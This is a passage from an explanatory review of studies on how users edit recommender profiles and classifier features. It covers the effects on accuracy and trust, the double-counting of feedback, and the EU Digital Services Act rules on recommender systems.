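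### Editing a profile directly

A user could edit the list of interests the system has inferred, instead of reacting to one video at a time. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested this with ten graduate students. The study's program, YourNews, built a profile of up to 100 weighted words from the articles a person had read, and ranked new articles by their similarity to it. In one version, students could see the profile and add or remove words, and the rankings changed at once. The other version hid the profile.

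The students collected news about school security with one version and about food contamination with the other. The version with the editable profile gave worse recommendations, and 75% of the articles the students selected for their reports were relevant, compared with 87% with the hidden profile. One student removed 15 words from the profile and added one, and only 30% of the top 20 recommendations were relevant. For two students who worked on the same topic and changed nothing, the figures were 94% and 100%.

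The similarity formula helps to explain how removing a word can do damage:

similarity = (profile · article) / (length of profile × length of article)

Suppose a profile gives "spinach" a weight of 4 and "coli" a weight of 3. An article about contaminated spinach with the same weights has a similarity of 1 to the profile. A recipe with weights of 4 for "spinach" and 3 for "garlic" has a similarity of 16/25, or 0.64. If the student removes "coli" from the profile, which looks like a meaningless fragment, both articles have a similarity of 16/20, or 0.8. The exclusion works as requested, but the scores no longer distinguish the outbreak article from the recipe.

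Ahn and colleagues estimated that removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one. This is weak evidence, since each topic had only five students and some may have edited more because their recommendations were already poor. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky's *NewsMe*, a study from the same university, also concluded that people should edit their profiles with caution.

Other results are more encouraging. Ahn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people did 15% better at searching when they could see and change the terms the system added to their queries. Letting people rate terms in LIMEADE's paper recommender did no significant harm, perhaps because a bad rating only added a training example, which could do less damage than deleting a word from a short profile.

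Large platforms now offer their own profile editors. TikTok has sliders for broad topics, and in December 2025 Instagram introduced a tool that shows users the interests it has inferred from their viewing and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of. Researchers are also working on finer control. *Compass* (2026), for example, proposes adjusting feeds continuously from users' reflections as they browse.

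There is little independent evidence about the platforms' editors. Kaplan and colleagues did not test TikTok's sliders, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* noted in 2025 that there were no audits of Instagram. A platform could turn a written request, such as Alice's "no betting", into a filter, a change of weight or a prompt for a language model. Each would fail in a different way, and Alice can't tell from typing the request which one she is getting.

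### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some rights over recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several ways to order its recommendations, users must be able to switch between them easily and at any time. Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests.

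Neither article requires a platform to stop recommending a topic when a user asks. Alice can switch to a feed without profiling, but she would lose the hockey recommendations along with the betting ones. She might still see some betting clips, since that feed can include clips that are popular.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could make these controls easier to test because it lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms. De Toni and colleagues suggest using this access to test their filter on data from platforms other than Kuaishou. Researchers could also compare what real users see before and after they use a control.

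## What user edits do to accuracy and trust

A model can follow an edit exactly and still make worse predictions. People can also trust a model less after correcting it, even if it seems to improve. Most experiments on these effects have used simple classifiers that a participant can correct in half an hour or less.

### Choosing words for a movie review classifier

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether people can improve a classifier by choosing its features. Their 25 participants were researchers and students with some training or experience in machine learning. Each worked on a random forest trained on 400 movie reviews to tell praise from criticism, using about 6,460 words and short phrases as features.

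The program showed each participant 56 of the most informative words, one at a time. For each word, it displayed ten snippets from reviews and the model's F1 scores with and without the word. If the participant judged the word irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the model. The program calculated the F1 scores on a separate set of 100 reviews, and the researchers kept another 2,500 reviews for a final test.

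Participants removed 28 words on average.

| Average F1 score | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reviews behind the scores on screen | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 unseen reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The model got slightly worse on unseen reviews, although it seemed to improve on screen. Wu and colleagues found that the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). This is a little puzzling, because an average change of −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people would normally be significant. Either way, about 17 minutes of work per person did not improve the model on average. Some people did end up with a better model, but its score rose and fell along the way, and the researchers found no pattern in the choices that led to success.

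They then simulated 97,200 editing sessions with movie reviews, tweets and spam emails, using three kinds of classifier. Some simulated users followed only the score on screen, some considered only how positive or negative a word was, and others weighed both as the participants had. The simulated users deleted words, replaced a word with phrases containing it, or fixed one misclassified text at a time. Each session ended when the user had rejected 1,000 changes in a row.

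None of these ways of deciding or editing improved the models significantly on average. Edits tended to help with 500 labelled examples, had no clear effect with 1,000 and made the models worse with 5,000. The size of the data set affected the final score much more than the edits did, so labelling more examples may be a better use of a person's time.

Wu and colleagues stress that they do not claim interactive machine learning fails. They tested one kind of edit on tasks with two possible answers, and their participants had no personal stake in the model and saw little of how it worked. The simulations also relied on a dictionary of positive and negative words, which lists "Oscar" as neutral although the word is often praise in a movie review.

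### Fixing what is on the screen

The gap between the two test results is a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of particular examples that don't hold for others. People can cause this by hand. Suppose Alice's program files 77 of 100 test messages correctly, and she tries 20 edits that have no real value. By chance, ten of the edits each correct a different message, and the other ten each cause a different message to be misfiled. If she keeps only the ten that helped, her score rises to 87%. On new mail those ten edits are as likely to hurt as to help, so she should still expect 77%.

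The experiment's scores were probably noisy enough for this to happen. Removing a single word appeared to change the F1 score by more than 0.04 on average, which is a lot for one feature out of 6,460. Training a random forest also involves chance, so two forests trained on the same words would still differ a little.

But the participants didn't follow the scores closely. The scores favoured removing about 26 of the 56 words, and participants removed 14 of those. Removing 28 words at random would have included about 13 of them. Participants relied mainly on whether a word sounded positive or negative. In a separate experiment with 100 online workers and made-up scores, this affected their choices about three times as much as the score did.

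People who rely on intuition can also make the mistake of dropping a word that looks neutral but is useful to the model. Wu and colleagues treat both mistakes as examples of local decisions, where people judge one word from the little they can see and don't know how removing it will affect the rest of the model.

Many removals may also have had little effect because the model used phrases as well as single words. Someone who removed "great" could leave "great movie", which would serve as a proxy. This suggests that excluding a few features from a large model often reduces accuracy only slightly, partly because other features carry the same information. That suits someone who only wants a tidier word list, but not the hiring manager, who needs to remove the information itself.

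### Why other studies found a benefit

Many earlier studies found that marking or editing words improved a classifier, partly because this feedback helps most when labels are scarce. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested the same task with two amounts of data. Participants saw 20 emails about hockey or baseball. Some labelled each email, while others named its three most useful words and said which sport they indicated. After the study, the researchers applied this feedback to naive Bayes classifiers.

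| Labelled emails at the start | Accuracy at the start | With 20 more labels | With advice about words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| 200 | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Advice about words helped more than labels in both cases, but its benefit fell from 9.7 percentage points to 1.4. The share of mistakes that the advice removed is a fairer comparison, because the stronger model had less room to improve, and this share also fell, from 41% to 25%.

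People in the earlier studies could often add features as well as remove them. People using EluciDebug added far more words than they deleted. Wu and colleagues' participants could only remove words, so they could not add a cue the model had missed.

The programs also differed in how strictly they followed an edit. Wu and colleagues' program removed every word that a participant rejected. Smith-Renner and colleagues' program raised a chosen word's weight by 20% for one sport and lowered it by 20% for the other, so a bad choice did limited damage.

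Wu and colleagues suggest that better explanations might have helped their participants, who saw only scores and snippets. Smith-Renner and colleagues' results give little support for this. Half of their participants saw the three words that most influenced the model in each email, but seeing these words changed the benefit of feedback by less than 0.2 percentage points. Explanations of the whole model might still help, as they may have in EluciDebug.

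No study has varied all of these factors together, so it isn't clear how much each one matters. Wu and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant to excluding features, because its participants could only remove them.

### Counting the same evidence once

Overfitting can also happen when a program shows users what it has learned before collecting their opinions. Suppose it shows a user an 80% probability that the word "great" is useful, and she agrees, partly because she saw that estimate. If the program treats her answer as independent evidence, it counts its training data twice.

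Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, designed a correction for this. The program assumes that the user has combined its estimate with her own knowledge according to the rules of probability, so it can work backwards to find what she added:

strength of the user's own evidence = odds in her answer / odds the program showed her

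An estimate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If she answers 90%, or 9 to 1, her own evidence has a strength of 9/4 = 2.25. The program multiplies its original odds by 2.25 and gets 9 to 1, matching her answer. Without the correction, it would multiply 4 by 9 and get 36 to 1. The table shows the result for one word considered alone, when the program has shown an estimate of 80%.

| User's answer | Result if the program treats it as independent | Result with the correction |
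|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |

The first row is the most troubling because the user lowered the estimate from 80% to 50%, but the uncorrected program treats 50% as no opinion and ignores her doubt.

Daee and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products. The model used 824 words and phrases as features but had only 500 training reviews, too few to learn every feature's value reliably. Participants used sliders to rate how likely 70 of the words were to be relevant. The sliders started at the program's estimates for 22 of the 45 people in the analysis and at zero for the other 23.

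For those who saw the estimates, feedback reduced the average squared error on unseen reviews from 1.835 to 1.744. The correction reduced it further, to 1.705, and improved the predictions for all 22 people. Feedback helped here even before the correction, perhaps because the program treated it as evidence about a word instead of deleting the words people disliked.

People don't combine evidence as neatly as the method assumes. Ten of the 22 said they had not paid much attention to the program's estimates, so there should have been less to correct in their answers. The correction still helped them, though less on average than it helped the others. It may also have removed some agreement that didn't come from seeing the estimates. The answers of people who never saw the estimates had a correlation of 0.33 with the estimates, presumably because some words were useful. For people who did see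 them, the correlation was close to zero after the correction.

A simpler safeguard is to test the final model on examples that weren't used in the editing. Wu and colleagues point out that some interactive tools, including EluciDebug, don't set aside any data, even for checking edits along the way. Setting data aside is easy for a company with thousands of labelled examples but hard for Alice, who has only a few messages from Bob and needs them all for training.

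### A good score for the wrong target

A visible score can also influence what people choose to predict. Companies often can't record the outcome they care about, so they train a model on something they can. A hiring model might predict past managers' ratings because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, studied how people choose such a target. They gave 48 students with some knowledge of machine learning a survey about college life during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, the students chose a target for a model meant to find people whose mental health had suffered, and in the other, for a model meant to find people whose academic work had suffered. They could use any of ten yes-or-no survey answers, or join two with "or",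 which gave 55 possible targets.

The program quickly trained a model for each target participants tried and showed its sensitivity, the share of people with the target answer whom the model correctly identified. One of the four versions gave no recommendations. The other three ranked the targets by sensitivity, by relevance to the goal, or by both combined. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the wording of each target with that of the goal. Each participant used two versions.

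People who saw no recommendations, or a ranking by sensitivity, chose targets that the model predicted better but that were less relevant to the goal. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards ones with higher scores. Seeing an estimate of relevance reduced this drift. Participants using every version described their final choices as moderately relevant, so those who had drifted may not have noticed.

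Some participants had seen the relevance score, so judging people's choices by that score alone would be circular. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated relevance from the participants' own comparisons of targets, and found the same pattern. They attribute the drift partly to rapid feedback, but every version of the program trained models quickly, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have chosen better with a slower one. The instructions also let participants decide how much sensitivity and relevance should count, so a less relevant choice was not necessarily a mistake.

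The same pressure could lead a user to undo an exclusion. Removing gender makes the hiring manager's model fit past decisions less well, so she could be tempted to restore it if the program shows only a score for that fit. The program could also show the gap between the average scores the model gives men and women, so she could see the benefit of the exclusion as well as the loss of fit. Guo and colleagues' results suggest this would help, though they did not test it.

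### Explanations without a way to respond

Smith-Renner and colleagues mainly studied how explanations and feedback affect people's attitudes to a model. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, one using a model that was 76.5% accurate and the other using one that was 94.4% accurate. Participants imagined using the model to sort their boss's email. Half saw an explanation, which highlighted the three most influential words in each message. Within each half, a third could not give feedback, a third could confirm or correct the model's label, and a third could name important words.

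The table shows the share of people who agreed that they would feel frustrated if they used the model.

| Model and explanation | No way to respond | Could correct labels | Could name words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Weak model, explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |
| Strong model, no explanation | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Strong model, explanation | 23% | 27% | 10% |

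With the weak model, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while the chance to respond did the opposite. People were most frustrated when they could see the model's reasoning but could not respond. The explanations seem to have done harm by revealing how badly the model worked. Participants complained that it highlighted the wrong words, and 77% of the words they named were not among the model's top three.

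Few people found the strong model frustrating, and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups that used it. But people who had to name important words without seeing the model's choices trusted it less than people who received no explanation and gave no feedback.

The researchers told people who gave feedback that the model would learn from it once they had reviewed all 20 emails, but never showed them any further predictions. The experiments therefore measured how people felt about a promised correction, and their trust might have changed if they had seen the result. With the weak model, 76% of those who had named words and 59% of those who had corrected labels expected it to do better on the next set of emails.

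Even among people who had given no feedback, 47% expected the model to improve. When Smith-Renner and colleagues showed this group an email that the model had misclassified earlier, 53% predicted that the model would now classify it correctly. Many participants believed that such programs learn just by running, and only 13% of the group recognised that the model had nothing new to learn from. Someone who keeps seeing the same mistake might therefore wait for the program to correct itself, when she needs to find a control or complain to the company.

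An explanation may be more useful if it concerns something the user can change. In *EXMOS* (2024), healthcare experts edited the training data of a model that predicted diabetes. Explanations of the data helped them more than explanations of the model, especially in understanding what had changed after an edit. Model explanations alone gave them too little to act on, but combining both kinds worked best.

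### When correcting mistakes lowers trust

Being able to correct a program doesn't always make people trust it more. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 people to judge whether a program had correctly drawn boxes around the faces in each of 90 photographs. About half also had to fix its mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed that it learned from their corrections after each round of 30 photographs.

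In fact, the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance. Over three rounds, the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total.

People who fixed the program's mistakes trusted it less and thought it was less accurate, even when it appeared to improve. The effect was fairly small, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing a mistake makes it easier to remember, while people quickly move past a correct result.

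The two groups differed both in whether they fixed boxes and in whether they believed the program was learning. In their 2026 follow-up, Honeycutt and colleagues separated these factors and kept accuracy at 80% throughout. People who fixed boxes were more likely to think the program had got worse, whether or not they believed it was learning. The follow-up's abstract also reports lower trust, but the difference was not significant in this experiment. Two of its four groups came from the original study, so it wasn't a fully independent test. The evidence that corrections reduce trust comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

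In the follow-up's two text classifier experiments, correcting the word lists had no significant effect on trust. The researchers suggest that people react differently when feedback is partly a matter of opinion. People can reasonably disagree about which five words in a passage are most important, but a missed face is clearly a mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, since one used photographs and the others used textbook passages.

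It isn't clear why feedback raised trust in Smith-Renner and colleagues' weak model but lowered it in the face detector. Smith-Renner's participants rated the model after it had supposedly learned from their feedback but before they saw any new predictions, so they could still hope for a large improvement. People using the face detector had already seen its results after two supposed updates. But disappointment can't fully explain their lower trust, because trust was also lower among those who saw the program improve. Redrawing boxes may have been more tedious than labelling emails or naming words.

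Control can also make people more satisfied without improving the results they get. All 21 people in LIMEADE's user study felt more in control, although their recommendations were no better. The 2026 follow-up describes a similar result for a program that recommended research papers to cite. People who could adjust its weights rated the same recommendations as more relevant, and often accepted one right after an adjustment.
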